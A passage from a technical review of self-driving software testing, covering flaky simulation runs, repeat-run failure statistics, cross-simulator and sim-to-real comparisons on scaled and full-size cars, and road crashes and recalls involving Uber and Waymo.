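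The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, but the rate for lane keeping falls from 67% to 1% when the test has only a road and no traffic. BeamNG alone therefore cannot explain the high rate. The two rows also use different measures of lane keeping. One counts how often the car crosses a line, and the other averages the car's position over the whole drive, which smooths out brief deviations.

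This explains why so few of *SDC-Scissor*'s tests were flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* reports that 1% to 5% were, depending on the definition of a failure. Those tests also put one car on an empty road in BeamNG and checked only whether it left its lane. With no other vehicles, a deviation of a centimetre is unlikely to lead to a different encounter, and it changes the result only if the car was already close to the limit.

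SDC-Scissor's developers discarded their flaky tests, which is common but risky. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared beneath the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and just missed it in others. Discarding all 40 would have removed these near misses, where a small change in timing decides whether there is a crash.

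### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If a test fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Huai and colleagues describe a scenario in which $p$ is about 0.2. Apollo's car approaches a vehicle waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped behind the other vehicle and avoided a collision. Otherwise it could pull alongside, turn left from a lane meant for driving straight, and hit that vehicle. A tester who runs this scenario once has a 20% chance of seeing the fault. Five runs raise the chance to $1-0.8^5$, or 67%.

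| Chance of failure in each run | Seen in 1 run | Seen in 5 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

The table also suggests that studies with ten runs undercount flaky scenarios. A scenario that fails in one run out of 20 on average would pass all ten runs in 60% of such studies.

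These probabilities can make a comparison of two test generators, the programs that search for dangerous scenarios, unreliable. Suppose two equally good generators each produce 100 scenarios, each with a 20% chance of failure. Running each scenario once gives about 20 failures per generator, with a standard deviation of four. In about a third of such comparisons, one generator will produce at least six more failures than the other and appear better. The generators' own random choices add variation.

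More runs can also reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose generator A produces ten scenarios that always fail, and generator B produces 40 that each fail 20% of the time. With one run per scenario, A finds ten failures and B about eight. With five runs, A still finds ten, but B finds about 27 scenarios that fail at least once. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports only one gives a misleading picture of what the generators can do.

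Amini and colleagues measured this effect with random tests. On Pylot, running 1,000 tests once each revealed 19 failures to keep a distance from other vehicles, while running them ten times each revealed 66. The repeated runs needed ten times as many simulations, so the experiment does not show whether repeating old tests is better than spending the same time on new ones. The method kept the worst of the ten results, which makes it more likely to record simulator glitches as well as real faults. A glitch that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs.

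Repeating every test takes a lot of computer time. A Pylot test took 5.6 minutes on average, so running 1,000 tests ten times each would take one computer 39 days. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a smaller check before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios run ten times each. At five minutes a run, 30 scenarios would take 25 hours. Amini and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict, from a test's settings and a single run, whether its scores would vary noticeably between runs. The classifier scored between 82% and 96% on a measure that combines the share of such tests it found with the share of its warnings that were right. A tester could then repeat only the tests it flags.

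### Reproducing and shrinking a flaky failure

Developers have to reproduce a fault to repair it. Huai and colleagues collected 658 scenarios from eight test generators in which Apollo's car had crashed, and ran each scenario nine more times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the crashes, and 471 (72%) occurred in all nine rounds. Some decline was inevitable because the team selected only scenarios that crashed on their first run, which excluded those that crash intermittently and happened to pass that run.

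DeFT avoids repeating the whole drive. It records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a crash and works out which ones the planner had received each time it made a plan. It then gives the planner the same messages again and checks that it produces the same path. This recreated the faulty plan in all 658 cases and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. It is useful for debugging, but it does not show how often the fault would cause a crash, because the car is not driven again. Rerunning only the planner also cannot reproduce faults in perception or steering.

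Developers also like to shrink a failing test, since a crash with two vehicles is easier to understand than one with ten. The standard method, delta debugging, removes part of the test and runs it again. If the test still fails, the removed part was unnecessary. Otherwise, the method puts it back and tries removing something else.

A flaky failure can make this method keep irrelevant parts of a scenario or remove important ones. Suppose a scenario fails in 20% of runs and the tool removes four parked cars that have nothing to do with the crash. If the tool runs the shortened test once, the test will pass 80% of the time, and the tool will wrongly put the cars back. Running each shortened test 14 times reduces the chance of this error to about 4%. But if a single failure in those 14 runs is enough for the tool to accept a removal, it may also remove something important. A shortened test that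 fails in only 2% of runs has a 25% chance of failing at least once in 14, so the tool could end with a scenario in which the crash hardly ever happens. The tool should compare failure rates before and after each removal, which takes many more runs.

### The same test in another simulator

Repeating a test cannot expose a defect that affects every run, such as a badly drawn road edge. A second simulator might, if its developers wrote their own graphics and physics. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to search for dangerous scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system, and found weaknesses in the system with each. But when they ran the same scenarios in both simulators, the safety violations differed noticeably, as did the movements of the cars and pedestrians.

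Because of these differences in movement, two runs with the same settings may not be the same test. If a pedestrian in one simulator takes 0.3 seconds longer to reach the road, a car at 50 kilometres an hour is about four metres further along by then. The detector may face an easier or harder scene even if both simulators draw people equally well. Testers can separate the effects of movement from those of rendering by replaying a fixed list of steering and braking commands in both simulators, without the network. If the cars end up in different places, the physics or the settings differ.

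Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined two simulators in *Two Is Better Than One*. They called BeamNG and the Udacity simulator "digital siblings" and used them to predict where a lane-keeping network would fail in a third simulator, the Donkey Car's digital twin. The method has four steps:

1. It generates difficult roads in each simulator separately.
2. It runs each simulator's roads in the other one.
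3. It groups the roads by the driving conditions they create and estimates how likely a failure is in each group.
4. It predicts a failure only where the two simulators agree.

The combined prediction matched the twin's failures better than either sibling simulator did alone. The twin is closer to the physical Donkey Car than the siblings are, but it is still a simulator, so the result does not show how many predicted failures would happen on a physical track.

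That method runs a separate search in each simulator and compares the results afterwards. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) instead run every candidate road in two simulators during the search. Roads that fail in both get higher priority for further changes than roads that fail in only one. With pairs drawn from three simulators, the share of failures that both simulators confirmed was about 50% higher than with a search in a single simulator. Because every candidate needs two simulations, the team also trained a model to predict when the simulators would disagree and used it to skip some of those runs.

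The gain in confirmed failures is partly built into the method, because a search that rewards agreement between two simulators should find more failures on which they agree. Agreement between simulators cannot show whether those failures are more likely to occur in a physical car.

### Shared errors and discarded faults

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong. Both may leave out glare and dirt on the lens, or turn the front wheels the instant the network gives a command. A test team may also introduce a shared error by using the same wrong steering unit in both. In an invented example, 20 of 100 scenarios would cause a failure on the physical vehicle. Each simulator produces failures in 16 of those 20 and false alarms in 16 of the other 80.

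| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails it | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Both fail it, with independent errors | 13 | 3 | 80% |
| Both fail it, with half the false alarms shared | 13 | 9 | 59% |
| Either fails it, with independent errors | 19 | 29 | 40% |

Requiring both simulators to agree removes most false alarms if their errors are independent, but far fewer if they share a cause of error. It also misses three more real failures than a single simulator does. Reporting a failure from either simulator misses only one of the 20 real failures, but developers have to examine 48 reports. A team looking for faults before a road test might accept that work, while a team choosing a few scenarios to rebuild on a test track would probably want agreement.

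A rule that requires two simulators to agree is most likely to discard faults that depend on something only one of them represents well. For example, if BeamNG models how tyres lose grip on a tight bend and a simpler simulator does not, the rule may discard a real fault when a car skids off the road only in BeamNG.

Flakiness can also look like disagreement between simulators. Suppose two simulators are identical and a scenario fails in 20% of runs in each. If a tester runs it once in both, the results will differ 32% of the time. Of the failures seen in the first simulator, 80% will not occur in the second, and the tester may dismiss them as defects of the first. Running the scenario 20 times in each and comparing the failure rates avoids most of these mistakes, but takes 20 times as many runs.

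### Mixing cheap and detailed simulators

Running every test many times in two detailed simulators often takes too much compute. Multi-fidelity testing, which *SimFusion* (2026) applies to automated driving systems, combines simulators that differ in detail and in how much compute they need. In its simplest form, a less detailed simulator screens many scenarios, and a more detailed one runs only those that seem most likely to cause failures.

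Suppose the fast simulator takes ten seconds per scenario and the detailed one takes five minutes. Running 1,000 scenarios in the fast simulator and the worst 50 in the detailed one takes about seven hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 in the detailed one. But the first stage can select only for dangers that the fast simulator represents. If that simulator gives the driving system the true positions of other cars, its results cannot show that a camera-based network fails to detect a grey car in fog.

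A tester can estimate how many failures the screen misses by also running a random sample of the rejected scenarios in detail. A sample of 50 adds about four hours. If two of them fail, about 4% of the 950 rejected scenarios, or 38, would probably fail too. Because this estimate rests on only two failures, the true number could plausibly be from about five to 130.

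## The same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles

Agreement between simulators, such as the digital siblings, doesn't show what a physical car would do. To check a simulator's result, researchers have to repeat the test on a physical vehicle and compare the two. Every physical run takes people, equipment and time, so these experiments are small, and their percentages are often calculated from only a few runs.

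### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo in a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ, at a closed test site in Concord, California. They recorded the site with a laser scanner and cameras, then built a copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, stops partway across and then walks on. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they stand still. A run is unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

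The team ran 1,294 versions of this scenario in the simulator, and about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones that became unsafe with slightly different timing, and two that stayed safe when the timing changed. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed about four hours to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

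| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
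| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The two tests that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track. Five of those runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of the other tests, 14 were safe. If the simulation results had been unrelated to safety on the track, at least five of the six unsafe runs would have come from the first two tests less than 1% of the time. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose what to try on the track.

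The experiment is too small to show how often a simulated failure recurs in a physical car. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 24% to 91%. The runs came from only two tests, so they probably weren't independent, and the true uncertainty is larger. For the tests that were safe in simulation, one of the 15 runs was unsafe, which gives a 95% interval from under 1% to 32%.

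That one unsafe run, in the third marginal test, was a missed fault. The car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The risk wasn't apparent from the simulated distance, which was the second largest of the seven and larger than the distance in one of the safe tests. It was apparent from the neighbouring tests, some of which were unsafe. Rerunning a scenario with slightly different timing can therefore reveal a risk that the margin from a single run doesn't show.

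The near miss may not have been due to an error in the simulator, though. The track equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended. The dummy walked at one metre a second, so starting it a second late would have put it a metre behind its simulated position when the car arrived.

To remove this difference, Fremont and colleagues took the timing recorded in four other track runs and simulated each run again five times. They measured the largest mismatch between two drives, counting a metre and a second equally. The average mismatch between a track run and its new simulations was between 5 and 11, while simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight slope properly. The team concluded that simulation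 could find useful tests but could not yet support guarantees about the physical car.

The researchers also replayed Apollo's records of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In four, Apollo switched repeatedly between waiting for the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before impact. The researchers don't diagnose the simulated failures this way, so a test could have been unsafe in the simulator for one reason and on the track for another. In that case, fixing only the fault that caused the simulated failure would leave the other in place.

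The 2.5-metre rule is also a crude test oracle because it measures distance from the car's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, but the side is 0.95 metres from it. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could be 0.3 metres from the bumper or 1.45 metres from the side, and the rule counts both cases as equally unsafe.

### Three steering models on a small track

A small car makes many more physical runs practical. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared a Donkey Car, one sixteenth the size of a normal car, with its digital twin in 642 one-lap runs. They used three steering designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps that a person had driven on the physical track and once on 30 laps driven in the simulator. The study therefore compares two separately trained networks of each design, and some of the differences between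 the physical and simulated results may come from training. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

The team then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 kinds of disturbance, such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness. Each was applied at five strengths to each of the three designs, which makes 285 conditions. Software added the disturbances in both environments, so the fog was artificial even for the physical car, although its motors and the light were real.

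The simulated cars failed in 197 of the 285 conditions and the physical cars in 206. The physical failures were more serious, with the car leaving the track without recovering in 191 conditions, compared with 152 in simulation. Some disturbances had very different effects in the two environments. With altered brightness, contrast or colour, DAVE-2 drove seven of 15 laps without a failure in simulation but only one of 15 with the physical car. With reduced image resolution, the physical cars did slightly better than the simulated ones.

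Stocco and colleagues gave each run a severity score based on how badly the car failed and how early in the lap. The simulated and physical scores were identical in 58% of conditions. The physical result was worse in 27% and the simulated result in 15%. Agreement on pass or fail was higher. The next table shows that agreement, reconstructed from the published counts. Those counts differ by two on how many conditions the simulated cars passed, so the lower row is approximate.

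| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | about 18 | about 181 |

The physical car failed 29% of the conditions that its simulated twin had passed (missed faults), while only about 9% of the simulated failures were false alarms. On Fremont and colleagues' track, false alarms were more common than missed faults. The car passed 14 of the 15 runs that had passed in simulation and failed five of the eight that had failed in simulation.

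Both results depend on how difficult the tests are, so neither is a general property of simulators. If a disturbance is so strong that hardly any network could drive with it, the simulated and physical cars will both fail, which makes simulated failures look very reliable. Similarly, simulated passes will look reliable if most tests are easy. The percentage of agreement on one set of tests is therefore hard to apply to another.

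The team also used an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every camera image to push the steering to one side. The attacked car failed in 32 of 36 simulated runs and 22 of 36 physical ones. Chauffeur failed eight of 12 runs in simulation and none on the track. No attack had a worse result on the physical car, though DAVE-2 could not have done worse there because all 12 of its simulated runs already had the worst possible score. Stocco and colleagues conclude that such attacks can safely be tested in simulation alone. However, ten of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms, so testing only in simulation would exaggerate the danger.

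The simulated cars had passed 86 disturbed conditions, and the team wanted to choose which of these to test physically. They selected the conditions in which each network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median. These 42 runs would have caught 21 of the 25 physical failures, compared with about 12 for 42 runs chosen at random. The team reports that this method misses only 5% of severe failures, but they calculated that percentage by dividing the four missed cases by all 86 conditions. The method misses 19% of severe failures, since there were only 21 of them.

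### Matching steering angles and different paths

On undisturbed laps, the physical and simulated networks of each design used much the same range of steering angles, with no statistically significant difference. But the cars' distances from the centre of the track differed significantly for all three designs, and the physical cars drove less smoothly.

A distribution of steering angles records how often each angle occurs but not when. Suppose a simulated car and a physical car receive the same commands, but the physical car's wheels respond a tenth of a second late. At the Donkey Car's top speed of 1.4 metres a second, it travels 14 centimetres in that time, on a track 52 centimetres wide. It can run wide in every bend even though the two distributions are identical. Stocco and colleagues suggest delays in the mechanical parts and noisier images as likely causes, but did not measure the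 two effects separately.

The physical car had no sensor for its position on the track, so the team trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. The estimate was off by 2.3 centimetres on average, or 4% of the track's width.

The car also drove worse when its battery voltage fell below 11.8 volts, so the team recharged the battery whenever that happened. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) recommends recording the vehicle's condition and the state of its software with each result. Without this record, a laboratory that repeats a test a month later cannot tell whether the driving network has become worse or the battery is low.

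### Vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests

When a simulated run and a physical run of the same test end differently, the cause may be a difference in what the sensors record (the perception gap) or in how the vehicle responds to commands (the actuation gap). Researchers can separate the two by making only part of the test physical.

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical vehicle moves while the simulator supplies its sensor data:

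1. A tracking system measures the position of the physical vehicle.
2. The simulator puts its virtual vehicle in the same position and draws the view from there.
3. The driving system receives this drawn image and computes a command.
4. The physical vehicle carries out the command, and the cycle starts again.

The vehicle can drive across an empty hall while its network receives images of a busy street. In a mixed-reality test, software inserts simulated objects into the vehicle's own camera images before the network receives them. For a distance sensor, the software keeps the nearer of the real and simulated values at each point, so a virtual box hides whatever is behind it.

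| Kind of test | Images | Vehicle's motion | Commands change the next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Real | None | No |
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Physical | Yes |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects | Physical | Yes |
| Physical test | Real | Physical | Yes |

If a failure occurs in both simulation and a vehicle-in-the-loop test but disappears in mixed reality, the simulated images are the likely cause. If it disappears as soon as the vehicle is physical, the simulated motion is the cause.

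### Failures in both directions

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests in simulated, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical settings. They used a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, and a motion-capture system that located the car to within a millimetre.

The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network trained on about 180,000 real camera images from the first test room. The modular system found obstacles by clustering the depth sensor's measurements, planned a path around them and followed it. In the easy scenario, the obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after a bend. In the hard one, the first obstacle stood in a bend and the second immediately after it. A third scenario used another room, with a different floor,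 background and track. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, other room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
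| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, other room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end system, the simulator produced five false alarms in the hard scenario and missed all three failures in the other room. Researchers who knew only about the false alarms might have concluded that the simulator was too strict and that they could therefore trust a simulated pass.

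The false alarms came from the simulated images. The car failed just as often in vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which combined physical motion with simulated images, as in simulation, and it never failed with real images. The network had trained only on real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones. Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, which is unsurprising because each one is mostly the real image.

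Lambertenghi and colleagues think the network failed in the other room because of visual changes that the simulator left out. The modular system, which used only depth and not the camera, completed all three of its physical runs in that room.

In the hard scenario, the modular system failed four of its eight physical runs and none of its eight simulated runs. With so few runs, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The team also kept repeating the physical test until at least four runs had succeeded, so the number of runs depended partly on the results.

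Even when two test setups produce the same number of failures, the failures may differ. In the two vehicle-in-the-loop failures, the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place than in the four physical failures. In mixed reality, the car hit the same obstacle as in the physical runs, and its lane departures were close to the physical ones but not identical.

### Driving with perfect obstacle positions

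To find out why the modular system failed on the physical track, the team switched off its obstacle detection and sent the planner the obstacles' true positions from the motion-capture system. They left the rest of the system unchanged.

| Source of obstacle positions | Failures in simulation | Physical failures |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own detection | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| True positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

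The physical car's failures disappeared when the planner received the true positions. The car used the same motors, steering and planner in both sets of runs, so its motion alone does not explain the failures, which depended on detection. The physical car detected some obstacles too late, while the simulator's cleaner depth data let the simulated car detect them in time. Motion may still have contributed, since a car with sharper steering might have avoided obstacles despite detecting them late.

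The team also measured how much the simulated and physical paths differed, using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, both without turning back. The distance was 1.37 metres with the car's own detection, on a track about four metres across, and 0.25 metres with true positions.

No similar test was possible for the end-to-end system. Its network turns an image directly into steering, throttle and braking commands, so there is no list of obstacles to replace.

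The good match between the paths doesn't mean that the simulated car moved realistically in every respect. When the team sent identical commands to both cars, the simulated one turned left with a radius 45% smaller than the physical one's, but turned right with a radius only 14% smaller. The developers of the twin had probably adjusted it to match right turns. (The figures for driving straight are hard to interpret, because they have the simulated car covering 30% more ground at a lower average speed.)

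Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these differences in motion, which was to be expected because it used the same physical car. The comparison mainly shows that the car repeats its movements reliably and that the tracking works.

### What a small indoor car cannot show

A scaled car can match a full-size car's timing or its sideways acceleration in a bend, but not both. A 1:16 car driving at 1.4 metres a second round a bend with a one-metre radius has a sideways acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. If the bend and the speed were both 16 times as large, the acceleration would be 31 metres per second squared, about three times the limit for tyres on a dry road. For the same sideways acceleration, the full-size car can go only four times as fast. It then receives four times as many camera images in the time it takes to travel its own length, so a one-image delay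 matters less than it does for the small car.

A full-size car also leans in bends, and its weight shifts forward when it brakes, which changes how well each tyre grips. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their platform may not capture such effects. They tested it indoors, around obstacles that never moved, so the results don't cover low sun, wet roads or a cyclist who changes direction.

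The small-scale results may also exaggerate the reality gap. The Donkey Car simulator's images are not fully photorealistic, and the team says this may have increased the number of disagreements. The team expects similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, though not of the same size, but the experiment can't test this. It shows that a simulator can produce both false alarms and missed faults for the same network, and that perfect obstacle positions can hide a real weakness.

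Researchers accept these limits because testing full-size vehicles is expensive. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, chose scaled cars because vehicle-in-the-loop tests with full-size ones need a lot of space and money. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test facilities, notes that even a minor collision can significantly damage a full-size vehicle and the track.

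Newer platforms try to make full-size or road-going tests safer by keeping the other traffic virtual. AD-VILS connects a real vehicle to a detailed simulator, and its developers checked it by comparing virtual results with those from real roads. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) links a physical vehicle by radio to CARLA and to the traffic simulator SUMO, where a "shadow" vehicle copies its movements. Its developers argue that simplified models of vehicle motion miss how a real chassis responds to steering. Such platforms can put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car without endangering anyone. But if the pedestrian exists only in simulated sensor data, the test can still miss the kind of detection failure that stopped the modular Donkey Car.

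### Real images and physical tests

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) of 235 studies gives an idea of how often researchers make such comparisons. It divides a test into six components and records for each whether it was real, simulated or a mixture:

- the scenario, meaning the road, weather and light;
- the actors, meaning other road users;
- perception, meaning the sensor data;
- localisation, the estimate of the vehicle's own position;
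- actuation, meaning steering, braking and the resulting motion;
- control, meaning the on-board computer and the driving software.

Under this division, a test needs more than real images to count as real. When researchers run a network on video from KITTI, the road, the other road users and the images are real, but there is no actuation, so the network's commands don't move a car. In a street rebuilt from recordings, the images are realistic and the car can move, but its motion is simulated.

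Even when a test uses a physical vehicle, whether it counts as evidence for a claim depends on which components the claim is about. Stocco and colleagues used a physical car but simulated the fog with an image filter, so the car's failures in fog show how it responds to the filter rather than to real fog. Recorded images are good evidence of whether a detector finds pedestrians in real light, but not of whether the car stops in time.

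Of the 235 studies, 132 compare simulation directly with reality or use matched tests. Only 34 report a safety outcome, such as the number of collisions, while 107 compare sensor data or the output of a perception system. Only three of the 235 measure sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety together.

The studies also rely heavily on a few shared testbeds. CARLA appears in 45 of them, far more than any other simulator, and KITTI is the most common dataset, used in 18. Full-size vehicles were used in 76 studies and small ones in nine, but a study may use a car only to collect recordings or to calibrate a sensor model. Four fifths of the studies released no code, data or other material, which makes it hard for another group to repeat their comparisons.

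Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and report all four combinations of pass and fail. They also want researchers to separate routine tests from borderline ones, where a small difference in timing can change the result.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already has a protocol for virtual tests. It requires physical tests alongside the virtual ones, as well as checks of the simulation, but it allows simulated cars to use idealised perception. In the Donkey Car experiment, idealised perception reduced the number of failures in eight runs from four to zero. A rating based on virtual tests that use idealised perception therefore depends on the physical tests to find late or missed detections.

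## Crashes and recalls on public roads, and the statistics of rare failures

Tests on tracks and with small cars cover situations that researchers set up. Public roads produce others, and two US agencies publish records of what went wrong there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes a report whenever a company recalls vehicles or their software. These records describe faults that remained in a system when it reached the road, whether or not the company already knew about them.

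### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar detected her about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Within the system's braking limits, the car could have stopped in roughly 41 metres.

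The system did not brake because it never predicted her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
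| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the delay a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

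The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the safety operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to expect that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. It also stopped disabling Volvo's emergency braking.

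Both companies simulated the crash afterwards. Uber's new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Volvo tested its emergency braking on 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be too favourable.

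A tester could easily have staged this scenario, a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, in an open simulator such as CARLA. But if the simulator gave the planner every object's true label, the label would never have changed and the fault would have stayed hidden. To expose it, the tester would have had to switch the labels on purpose or use simulated sensor data that confused the system in the same way. An offline test on single images could have revealed the wrong labels but not the loss of the object's earlier positions.

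### Gates and chains

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that the regulator had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported later. Nobody was injured. Waymo had found the problem itself and was already working on it when NHTSA began its investigation. It had installed corrected software across the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, months before the recall, and says the update made these collisions much less likely.

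The field for the cause is blank. Waymo writes only that the collisions resulted from how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. These two explanations require different tests. If the car detected a chain and drove on, a simple simulator with true object positions could reproduce the fault. If the car failed to detect the chain, the simulator would need an accurate model of the sensors. At 30 metres, two laser beams separated by 0.2 degrees are about 10 centimetres apart, so a level stretch of chain two centimetres thick can lie between them. Whether a simulated scanner detects it may depend on details such as the width of each beam.

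### A school-bus fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's cars had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted what other road users would do in a new way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this change caused some cars that were stopping or waiting for a school bus to classify themselves as blocking it. They then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

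NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency began investigating after a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for driving around stopped school buses, and of no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way.

A school bus with a stop arm is easy to add to a simulator, but many existing tests would still have missed the fault. A test that counts only collisions would have passed all of these cars, and a four-second test such as NAVSIM's could have ended before a waiting car set off again. The most useful test would have run the old and new software through the same long stop and checked whether the car moved while the stop arm was still out.

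The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation of the driving software alone would not include the assistant's mistake.

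On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has made further improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

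Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. Each covers 4,488 cars, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes as the whole driverless fleet. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives details from the filings.

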